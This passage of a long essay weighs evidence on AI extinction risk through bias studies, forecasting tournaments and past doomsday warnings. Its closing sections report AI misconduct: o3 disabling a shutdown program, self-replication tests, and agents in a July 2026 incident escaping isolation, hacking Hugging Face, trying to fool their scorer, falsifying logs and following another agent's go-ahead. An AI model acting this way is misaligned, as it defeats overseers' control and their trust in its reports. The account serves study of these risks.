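At the online tournaments, the effect was still about 80% as strong on the second day, but the researchers could not follow anyone for longer. No experiment described here tests people who have spent years working on a speculative cause. They have argued one side for far longer than 15 minutes, and their salaries and friendships may depend on it. But they have also had more time to meet good objections, and unlike the debaters, they chose their side, perhaps because the evidence favoured it. The experiments therefore don't justify multiplying seven points by the number of hours these people have worked, or assuming that the bias stops growing after the first afternoon.

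### Whether skill with numbers helps

People drawn to expected-value arguments tend to be comfortable with numbers and might hope this protects them from self-deception. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested this idea on 1,111 American adults. Some saw the results of an imaginary skin cream trial and had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse.

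The numbers were chosen to mislead. Suppose 200 users of the cream get better and 100 get worse, while 90 non-users get better and 30 get worse. Two-thirds of users improve, compared with three-quarters of non-users. Yet the cream seems to work, because more users improve than get worse, and more users than non-users improve. Other participants saw the same figures as the skin-cream group, but labelled as showing whether crime had risen or fallen in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns.

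Across all versions, 59% of people got the answer wrong. In the skin cream version, people who were better with numbers did better, whatever their politics, and 75% of roughly the top tenth in numeracy were right. In the handgun ban version, only 57% of that group were right, and their answers depended on whether the correct one suited their politics. Kahan and colleagues estimated that people with weak numerical skills were 25 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it suited their politics. For people with strong skills, the gap was 45 points. Those with strong skills seem to have done the harder calculation mainly when their first impression was unwelcome.

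The difference between those gaps was 20 points, with a large margin of error of plus or minus 16, and other researchers have had trouble finding it. Ballarini and Sloman, in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, found that people read political data in a biased way, but did not find that more numerate people were more biased. Kahan objected to researchers calling such a result a failure to replicate his own, because their study differed from his in the number of participants and in how widely they varied in numeracy and ideology, according to an email that Gelman (2018) reproduces on his blog.

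That defence has become harder to sustain. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists four more teams that didn't find the effect, and a fifth, Stagnaro and colleagues in 2023, that took account of criticisms of earlier replications and still didn't find it. One of these studies was large and preregistered. In Sweden, Lind and colleagues even found that numerate people were less biased about immigration and crime. It is also unclear what these tests measure, since some people may read the table correctly and then give the answer that suits their side.

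The evidence that people misread data in partisan ways is therefore much stronger than the evidence that intelligence makes this worse. Being good with numbers is not a good reason for a donor to distrust her conclusions. The skin-cream results give her reason to think that her skill helps when she has no stake in the answer, but the handgun results give her reason not to rely on it when she does.

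### Biases that favour neglect

Other biases can make people worry less about extinction, whereas the experiments described so far might seem to count against those who do worry. *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind* (Schubert and Caviola, 2024) reviews research on why people who want to help others so often choose ways that do little good. One cause is scope neglect, a weak response to the scale of what they could achieve. They may feel much the same about a disaster that kills thousands and one that kills billions.

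Experts surveyed estimate that the best charities do at least 100 times as much good as the average one, but most people greatly underestimate the difference. Telling them about it makes them more willing to give effectively, though by less than one might expect. Schubert and Caviola point out that nobody would knowingly pay $100,000 for a phone they could buy for $1,000. Yet people accept similar waste when they give, because they see charity as a matter of personal taste, more like choosing a restaurant than a pension.

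People also favour those who are close to them in time or distance, and they underrate indirect ways of doing good. All these biases work against extinction prevention. Most of the people it might help would live in the future, and much of the work is research whose benefits nobody can see. The professional who accepted the arguments about existential risk but couldn't feel their importance may have had an ordinary human reaction to large numbers and distant people. That lack of feeling is very poor evidence that the danger is imaginary.

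Schubert and Caviola openly treat effective altruism as the ideal and measure people against it. Someone who thinks she owes more to her neighbours than to strangers would call that preference a value rather than a bias. Scope neglect is harder to defend this way, since almost everyone agrees that saving two lives is better than saving one. Many of the studies are also limited to single donations, because decades-long careers are much harder to study.

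Scope neglect doesn't always lead people to neglect extinction risks either. A person who responds weakly to differences between large numbers may respond just as weakly to differences between small ones. If 1 in 10 billion and 1 in 10 trillion both feel to her like "a tiny chance", she may give the same amount in either case, although her gift would do a thousand times less good in the second.

The movement also attracts unusual people. Few people care both about helping distant strangers and about helping as effectively as possible, and moral arguments seem to persuade mainly those who already lean that way. A woman who found the arguments compelling at once can't tell from her quick agreement whether she is seeing past a common bias or simply has a temperament that suits them.

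### What reduces the bias

Kunda lists several experiments in which telling or paying people to be accurate failed to remove a bias, including one by Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston in 1984. People need a better way of reasoning as well as the desire to be right. Extra effort can even make predictions worse. When people expected to justify their predictions about someone, irrelevant details about that person weakened those predictions more than usual, apparently because people were thinking harder about everything they had read.

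Lord and his colleagues had more success with the specific instruction to consider the opposite. Schwardmann and colleagues cite this experiment and later work as evidence that prompting people to focus on the other side of an argument can make their reasoning more balanced. Merely hearing the other side seems to do less. After an hour of debate, the online debaters could name 25% more arguments for their opponents' side than before, but the gaps between the two sides hadn't clearly narrowed.

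The gap between debaters with different political leanings did narrow, from 4.6 points on questions of fact before the debates to 1.4 afterwards. Debaters drew their sides by lot, so many had to argue against their own politics, but none had to argue against the side they drew. The researchers suggest that disagreements last when people have to keep defending their side. If so, the woman might learn more from making the case for bed nets for an hour than from listening to someone else make it for an evening.

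Timing also affects bias. In a mock trial with 94 participants, people who learned which side they were on before reading the case disagreed more about a fair settlement than people who learned it afterwards. When others repeated this study, its effect roughly halved but remained substantial. Similarly, Philip Tetlock found that telling people they would have to justify a judgement reduced bias only if he told them before they saw the evidence.

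The woman liked the people arguing for extinction prevention when she read their arguments, but she can still decide what would count against the cause before she reads the next report on it. She can also write out the case for each option in turn and estimate the risk after each. If she is like the debaters, her estimate will lean towards whichever case she wrote last, and the gap between the two estimates will roughly indicate how much of her confidence comes from having argued for one side.

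## What forecasting studies show about who may be mistaken

A woman who has estimated the risk for herself can also compare her figure with other people's, but well-informed people disagree about AI. If they agreed, the gap between her figure and theirs would suggest how far she had talked herself into the cause. Rose Hadshar, in a summary written with the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to improve forecasts, lists earlier estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity within about a century. Ord's is 10%. A quick survey that Bostrom and Anders Sandberg held at a conference gave 5%, the forecasting website Metaculus gave 1.9%, and James Fodor gave 0.0005%. The estimates differ in date and definition, but that can hardly explain why the highest is 20,000 times the lowest.

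These figures came from individuals, people answering quickly, or whoever chose to visit a website. In 2022 the Institute ran a more careful exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, to see what knowledgeable people would conclude if they had months to argue and money at stake.

### The 2022 tournament

The tournament's 169 participants were 80 experts in AI, nuclear war, biology or other fields connected with extinction, and 89 superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions, such as who will win a foreign election. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped to run the tournament, describes its four stages in Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Participants first made forecasts alone. They then revised their numbers in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters.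 Next, the organisers merged the teams, so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage and wrote more than five million words.

Forecasters can't be paid for correctly predicting extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the money. For dates after 2030, the organisers instead used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for accurately predicting the other experts' and superforecasters' forecasts. They also offered prizes for good explanations.

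The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. Extinction here means a population below 5,000, and a catastrophe is an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the rows on AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in that row's subject.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
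| Extinction from nuclear war | about 0.5% | about 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |

The 3% estimate comes from only 29 people. They and the superforecasters differed by a factor of eight on extinction from AI, and neither group changed its estimate much after four months of argument. The two groups agreed on natural causes, where the past shows roughly how often large asteroids hit the Earth. Karger takes this agreement as evidence that experts don't simply exaggerate every small probability. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that people who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for nuclear war and biological risks, so some of the disagreement may be about how fragile the world is in general.

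The superforecasters also expected advanced AI this century. Their median date for it was 2060, compared with 2046 for the experts. In the tournament, the 78 superforecasters who also answered a later survey gave extinction from AI by 2100 a median probability of 0.225%. In the survey, they put it at 1% if AI that can cheaply replace human labour arrives by 2070. The experts' figures were 2% and 6%. Assuming that such AI arrives therefore narrows the gap only from a factor of nine to a factor of six.

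Asking for percentages may have raised the estimates. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds gave extinction estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An Institute employee commented under the announcement that the effect was probably smaller among the forecasting study's participants, because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a tenfold effect would be larger than the gap between the experts and the superforecasters.

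The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts were less worried than the rest. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.088%, and the top fifth of experts, only five people, put it at 0.24%. If people who are better at predicting others' forecasts are also better at predicting the distant future, the lower estimates deserve more weight. But Hadshar points out that superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting one another's forecasts, and superforecasters are a fairly small social group who often discuss forecasts together.

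### How the forecasts have turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the scores. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

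| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematical problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The results aren't independent, because faster progress in language models would raise all four at once. Counted as a single piece of evidence, they favour the experts' view of AI progress by about three to one. Multiplying the four ratios together would give about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the results were independent.

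Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their error on AI. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts' forecast of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air was about twice that of superforecasters, and the true amount was far below both. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

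Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but still didn't beat the trend rule.

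Short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about extinction, so the woman can't use it to decide whom to believe. More questions will close in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. The extinction forecasts themselves are almost impossible to score. If humanity survives to 2100, the odds that 0.38% was the right forecast rather than 3% will rise by less than 3%.

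Other forecasters did become more worried as AI improved. The blogger Scott Alexander noted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that the Metaculus estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% in the summer of 2022 to 15% a year later. The tournament ended before ChatGPT came out, so its figures may be lower than those the participants would have given in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute has since announced that it will repeatedly survey a panel of experts about AI progress, which should make such changes easier to follow.

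### An attempt to settle the disagreement

In April and May 2023 the Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk: eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven concerned experts. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and by video. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, and the journal *Risk Analysis* later published the work as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

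The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of this small change had little to do with the arguments. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4.

Opponents who work together often fail to agree. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of researchers who had collaborated with people they disagreed with. About 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated.

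The participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's view on a larger one. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a fairly good crux. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, she will lower her estimate to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two new estimates average 25%, as they must if she is consistent. The question is still worth asking because she would lower her estimate a great deal if the event happened.

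None of the questions would bring the two sides close to agreement. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics put the chance of this at about 1%, and said that such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that there is probably no single question whose answer would greatly reduce a large disagreement, because if one existed, the two sides would already disagree less.

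Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that the two sides had not simply misunderstood each other. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, and the median sceptic had worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31, which is less than a working week. Karger sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement, though there is also no evidence that it would not have. Different expectations about the years up to 2030 also explained little of the disagreement.

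Their expectations about the longer run differed much more. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics in 2450. But both groups thought that AI would very probably outperform people in almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. The sceptics also gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years that included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. The sceptics were therefore not confident that AI would turn out well, and many found even their own estimates for this century worryingly high.

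The two sides also reasoned from different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and expected humans to fare badly once machines were far more capable than people. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted demonstrations. This difference resembles Karnofsky's contrast between relying on one long calculation and limiting the influence of each argument. People can disagree about which method is better even if they agree on the facts about AI.

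Public debate seems to divide in a similar way. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down guests' arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, the guests disagreed mainly about cause and effect and about what will happen, and rarely about present facts. Differences over values mattered more when they discussed AI's effects on human relationships. The guests on one podcast are not a fair sample of informed opinion, and the reasons people give in public may not be the ones that persuaded them.

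### Who chose and paid the participants

The tournament's organisers posted a notice on the effective altruism forum, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, offering people who had studied existential risk between $2,000 and $10,000 to take part, depending on their effort and accuracy. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in extinction. An expert's higher estimate could come from knowledge, but people already worried about extinction may also have been more likely to study it and to join the tournament.

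Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, did not fund the tournament, according to the notice by Luke Muehlhauser. It did fund the 2023 project, and its staff and others in the effective altruism movement suggested the concerned participants. This doesn't seem to have tilted the result, since the concerned group persuaded almost nobody. But the Institute picked that group for its alarm and the other for its scepticism, so neither the concerned group's median of 25% nor the sceptics' median represents what AI experts in general believe. The experts in the tournament had said 3%.

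For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of surprising new evidence. Relying on colleagues this way is sensible, but it also means that ten people who share a view and rely on one another provide less evidence than ten who reached it separately.

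### Whether to move towards the other side

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann that would prevent this kind of deadlock under certain conditions. If two perfectly rational people start with the same probabilities, and their rationality and current beliefs are common knowledge between them, they must give the same probability. In practice people often start with different probabilities, as the two sides in 2023 seem to have done. The theorem therefore doesn't show that either side was irrational, though it doesn't rule out bias either.

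In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suspect that participants in the tournament were biased. They find the deadlock less puzzling if participants were looking for support for what they already believed, on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong, than if they were weighing the evidence methodically. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other participants were about the long run.

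The extreme forecasts may be sincere, because someone can believe that AI is safe now but will be dangerous later. Misjudging what other people believe is harder to excuse, and the woman could easily do it herself. If most of the people she talks to worry about AI, she may think informed opinion is closer to her own than it is. She can correct that by looking up the numbers, whatever she then decides about extinction.

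Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33% when he read the tournament's results. He saw a strong case for lowering it by taking the outside view, which means judging a claim by how similar claims have fared rather than by its own details. He thinks people who deny the Moon landings should trust the experts over their own reasoning, so it seemed hypocritical to make an exception for himself.

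Alexander was reluctant to defer because of an account by Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters in the tournament. McCluskey had noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the people he dealt with, and many of the superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype. He also thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. Alexander himself found the sceptics' arguments poor, and joked that by refusing to defer he was following the example of the experts and superforecasters, who had not deferred to each other. He lowered his estimate only to between 20% and 25%.

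The later scores give McCluskey some support, since superforecasters did underestimate AI. But participants in the saliva test experiment were slower to accept bad news than good news. A person who finds every opposing argument poor may also be slow to accept unwelcome conclusions, so their impression of the arguments is weaker evidence than it feels.

Deferring can also mislead other people. If everyone moves towards the average and reports the result as an independent opinion, the next person to survey them will count the same views several times. One compromise Alexander considers is to act on the outside view while keeping one's own estimate intact, so that others can still learn from it.

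How far she should move also depends on how she combines the figures. Suppose she thinks the two groups in the 2023 project are equally likely to have the right probability. The average of their final medians, 20% and 0.12%, is about 10%. Another common method, taking the square root of the product of their odds, gives about 1.7%. The simple average follows from her even split, and it raises the sceptic's figure more than eightyfold while only halving the believer's. With uneven weights, the average would stay above 1% unless she gave the concerned group less than about a 4% chance of being right.

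A small chance of a high estimate can dominate that calculation, like the 1% credence in the time of perils. The result also depends on whom the organisers invited. The simple average of the tournament's medians, 3% and 0.38%, is only 1.7%, and it would have been higher if the project had recruited more alarmed people. Her belief shouldn't depend on who was invited, so she has to judge how well informed and how independent each group is before she averages their estimates.

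The choice between these figures may matter less to her gift than it seems. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate of the risk is 0.1%, slightly below the sceptics' 0.12%, and they expect $1 billion to cut that risk by a hundredth. She could accept the sceptics' figure and still think her money would reduce the risk by as much as Greaves and MacAskill suggest. But she would need a reason to believe that $1 billion can remove a hundredth of the risk, and she can't get one from a forecast of extinction.

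The Institute asked the tournament's participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among ways of reducing existential risk, with no option to fund other causes such as bed nets. Both experts and superforecasters gave the largest share to AI risk. Superforecasters gave more to nuclear risk than to AI risk only in the survey after the tournament, when they had to divide $50 billion in a hypothetical world that spent nothing on any of these risks.

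## The record of past warnings, including warnings about AI

People have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years, and they have always been wrong. On the outside view, a new prediction of extinction therefore seems likely to be wrong too. Briggs (2022), in *The AI messiah*, applies this argument to AI. He imagines a man announcing that God is coming, perhaps in 20 years and perhaps in 200, and that people will have heaven on earth if they prepare and die if they don't. Briggs thinks most arguments for spending heavily on AI safety have the same form, and he gives arguments of that form almost no weight because every earlier one has been wrong.

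Secular experts have also expected the world to end. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, Zvi Mowshowitz repeats a well-known story about the RAND Corporation, which planned American nuclear strategy. Its employees reportedly put nothing into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to need the money. They did live that long, but Mowshowitz thinks their view may have been reasonable, given how close the Cold War came to nuclear war.

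A long run of failed predictions lowers the chance that the next one will come true by less than people may think. Suppose 100 groups have predicted doom by a certain date and all were wrong. The French mathematician Laplace devised a rule for someone with no other information, which puts the chance that the next prediction comes true at 1 ÷ (100 + 2), or about 1%. Lowering that to 0.1% would take about 1,000 failures. The rule is crude, because it gives a street preacher's prediction the same chance as a physicist's, and a person who began by thinking doom very unlikely would end with a lower figure. But 1% is still eight times the sceptics' final median in the 2023 forecasting project. To get much lower, a critic needs to know why the earlier predictions failed.

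### A famine that didn't come

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the American biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and other countries killed millions in that decade, far fewer than he predicted. Ehrlich also doubted that India could feed another 200 million people by 1980, but its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970, largely because farmers planted new high-yielding varieties.

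Defenders of a failed warning often say it failed because people acted on it. Ehrlich can't use this defence, because he wrote that people would starve "in spite of any crash programs". He deserves some credit for making a prediction clear enough to be proved wrong. But in 2009 he and his wife, Anne Ehrlich, wrote that perhaps the book's most serious flaw was that it had been much too optimistic about the future. By then they no longer gave a date for the disaster, so nothing that happened could count against their prediction.

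Ehrlich also lost a famous bet with the economist Julian Simon, who wagered in 1980 that five metals would become cheaper over ten years, after allowing for inflation. All five did, and Ehrlich sent him a cheque for $576.07. But Simon may have won by luck, so his win is weaker evidence for optimism than it looks. In *Luck or Skill?* (2010), Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski checked the same bet for every ten-year period since 1900 and found that Ehrlich's side would have won more than 60% of them.

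The best-known study of how believers respond to a failed prediction is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, announced that a flood would destroy much of the world on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. Festinger and his colleagues sent observers to join the group in secret. According to the book, when neither the flood nor the saucers came, the members decided that their faith had saved the world. They had avoided publicity before but now tried hard to win converts. Festinger thought that people who have given up a great deal for a belief find its failure so uncomfortable that they look for others to share it.

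This story, which writers have long used to explain why movements survive their own mistakes, may be largely untrue. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), Thomas Kelly used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that the group had been seeking converts well before the predicted date, and that afterward Martin recanted and the group soon broke up. Kelly also found that the observers influenced the group by inventing psychic messages, and that Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted having "precipitated" the climax. Kelly accuses the researchers of knowing that their main claims were false. That is a serious charge to accept from a single article, but even without it, a study of one small group that included undercover psychologists is weak evidence for a general law.

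The American preacher William Miller persuaded thousands of people that Christ would return by 22 October 1844. When Christ didn't return, many left the movement, while others reinterpreted the date and founded what became the Seventh-day Adventist Church. The woman with $2,000 therefore can't assume that people who worry about AI would keep a refuted belief or that they would drop it, but she can ask whether they have named a result that would change their minds.

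### A disaster that may have been repaired

In the late twentieth century, many computers stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. Experts warned of failures in banks, power stations and aircraft. By common estimates, governments and companies worldwide spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and fixing the faults. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

Programmers who had worked on repairs for the year 2000 bug thought they had prevented a disaster, while critics thought none would have happened anyway. The quiet new year fits both accounts, and choosing between them requires looking at places that did less. Italy and several other countries started late and spent little, yet had no more trouble than the United States or Britain. This counts against the most alarming forecasts. But those countries often ran software that American firms had already corrected,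 relied less on computers, and could repair faults in the days after they appeared. The bug was certainly real. An uncorrected hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated mothers' ages, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong estimates of their risk of having a child with Down's syndrome.

If AI never causes a catastrophe, people can have the same argument about AI safety work, but they will have no case like Italy for comparison.

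### Warnings that were right

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, scientists can sometimes tell whether action prevented it or the warning was wrong by measuring the danger itself. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would drift into the upper atmosphere, release chlorine and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Nobody had seen this happen, and manufacturers called the theory speculative. The United States banned most uses of the gases in spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that more than a third of the ozone over their Antarctic station was disappearing each spring. Two years later governments agreed in Montreal to limit the gases. That same year, aircraft flying into the ozone hole found that ozone fell sharply where the level of a chlorine compound rose.

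People acted on the ozone warning, and we still know it was sound because researchers could measure the gases, the chlorine and the ozone separately, and watch the damage slow as production fell. Molina and Rowland had the mechanism broadly right, but they didn't foresee that the damage would appear first over Antarctica, where the ozone hole depends on chemical reactions in polar clouds.

Some warnings about pandemics have proved right and others wrong. In 1976 American officials feared that a strain of swine flu found at an army base would cause a pandemic like the one in 1918. The epidemic never came, and the officials stopped the vaccination programme after more than 40 million people had been vaccinated and several hundred of them had developed a paralysing illness. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a panel set up by the World Health Organization and the World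 Bank, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill tens of millions. Covid-19 appeared within months, and the World Health Organization estimates that it led to about 15 million deaths in its first two years.

*On AI Doom*, an essay in a personal newsletter, describes how little the later warnings achieved. The managers of America's emergency medical stockpile asked for only $1 billion, mostly for vaccines against anthrax and smallpox, and Congress gave them $700 million. On 26 February 2020 the head of the World Health Organization pointed out that there were fewer than 3,000 cases outside China, without mentioning how fast the number was growing. According to the essay, officials prepared for what they could easily imagine, such as the anthrax attacks that killed five Americans in 2001. That explanation is a guess about their thinking, but it fits the spending.

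A person who judged pandemic warnings by the false alarm of 1976 would have dismissed the warning in 2019. She could have learned something from the earlier mistake about how officials handle uncertainty, but nothing about which viruses would appear later. None of these warnings concerned extinction, though, and nobody can point to a correct extinction warning in the same way.

### What survivors can't observe

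If 1,000 planets each face ten dangers in turn, with a 50% chance of extinction from each, on average about one will survive all ten. Its inhabitants can look back on ten warnings and ten survivals and conclude that such warnings are always wrong. People on a safe planet would have the same history, so a population can't tell from its survival alone which kind of planet it lives on.

Survival can still be evidence of safety. If there were 1,000 safe planets as well as the 1,000 dangerous ones, nearly all the survivors would live on safe planets, and a survivor who knew this could be confident that hers was one of them. But we don't know what other planets there are, and philosophers disagree about whether we may reason as though we had been picked from such a group. We can also see some evidence despite the filter, such as plagues that killed a third of a population, wars that nearly happened,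 and the fossils of other species. The RAND employees survived, but the close calls they worried about are still on record.

Past survival is also a poor guide to new dangers because humanity had not yet faced them. Humanity lasted hundreds of thousands of years without nuclear weapons, and those years provide no evidence about how safely it can live with them.

### Choosing what to compare AI with

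The outside view also requires a comparison class, the group of earlier cases used to judge the new one. Briggs chooses predictions that a godlike being will soon arrive and bring either paradise or death. Readers who disagreed with him offered other classes. They argued that a physicist who predicted atomic weapons in 1942 would have sounded mad, as would a scout who told the Aztec emperor in 1519 that a few strangers in big boats threatened his empire. The success rate is zero for religious prophecies but alarmingly high for warnings about outsiders with better weapons.

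Each side can pick its cases after seeing how they ended. People remember the physicist and the scout because they were right, and forget the scouts who raised false alarms over fishing boats. A fairer method is to look at why earlier predictions failed and check whether the new one shares the fault. Martin predicted a flood with no cause that anybody could investigate, while Ehrlich had a cause but underestimated how quickly farmers could respond. The worry about AI resembles Martin's story in its plot but Ehrlich's in its reasoning, so his failure is the more useful comparison. People who fear AI may be making the same mistake if they underestimate how quickly others will respond to the danger.

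Under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the 2023 project, a commenter listed things that had never happened: nobody had built an AI with general intelligence, cheap and easily copied technology had never killed more than a million people, and no factory system could run without humans. The commenter thought the concerned group relied on long arguments because they had to explain why the future would be different, while sceptics could simply point to the list. Another commenter replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whoever has to make them, and added that people who work on AI safety have more reason to be biased than superforecasters. If the AI safety workers are right, they are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster loses little by raising a risk estimate from 0.1% to 2%.

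People who warn about AI have begun to make claims that others can check before any catastrophe, so all of this matters less than it otherwise would.

### Tests that the sceptics chose in advance

The sceptics in the 2023 project had already named findings that would change their views. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, their leading questions were about lethal technologies and evidence of AI seeking power in harmful ways, as well as Rosenberg and colleagues' question about whether an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The concerned group would have become less worried if years passed without such abilities appearing. Because both sides said this before the results were known, neither can easily change its criteria afterwards, as Ehrlich did.

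In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced systems, published *RepliBench*, which tested five AI models on 20 kinds of task involved in copying themselves. Given ten attempts, the best model was more likely than not to succeed at 15 of the 20, but at only nine in their hardest versions. The models struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies running reliably, and the institute concluded that they were not yet a credible threat. Developers have since released much more capable systems, so the results are out of date.

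The evidence on shutdown is harder to interpret. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down partway through. OpenAI's model o3 disabled the shutdown program in 7 of 100 runs despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the behaviour disappeared when the instructions stated plainly that shutting down took priority over finishing the problems. The model may therefore have been resolving a conflict between two instructions rather than trying to preserve itself. This is somewhat reassuring, but a safety measure is weak if it works only when the instructions are perfectly worded.

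### The intrusion of July 2026

A much larger incident occurred outside any planned test of misbehaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. It ran tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that carry out tasks by themselves, with weaker safeguards than its public products. It meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet, but they got around the restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

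OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. Agents also worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records the researchers examined contained small falsifications.

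The agents were trying to cheat. Their written reasoning shows them looking for a way to fool the program that would score them. The test's designers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Many agents already had the answer they needed but carried on because they wrongly believed that the program would also check how they had found it, so the attack did not improve their scores.

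In July, before the full reports appeared, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models may not have thought of what they were doing as cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things". The August evidence supports the claim that the agents didn't want to do damage, but not that they failed to recognise a boundary. Wijk and colleagues found that agents described the attack in their reasoning as unethical and outside their assigned task, but joined anyway because they expected the results to be useful and were inclined to help other agents.

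OpenAI describes one agent that wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and stopped. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead within six minutes, and the first agent treated this as permission. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

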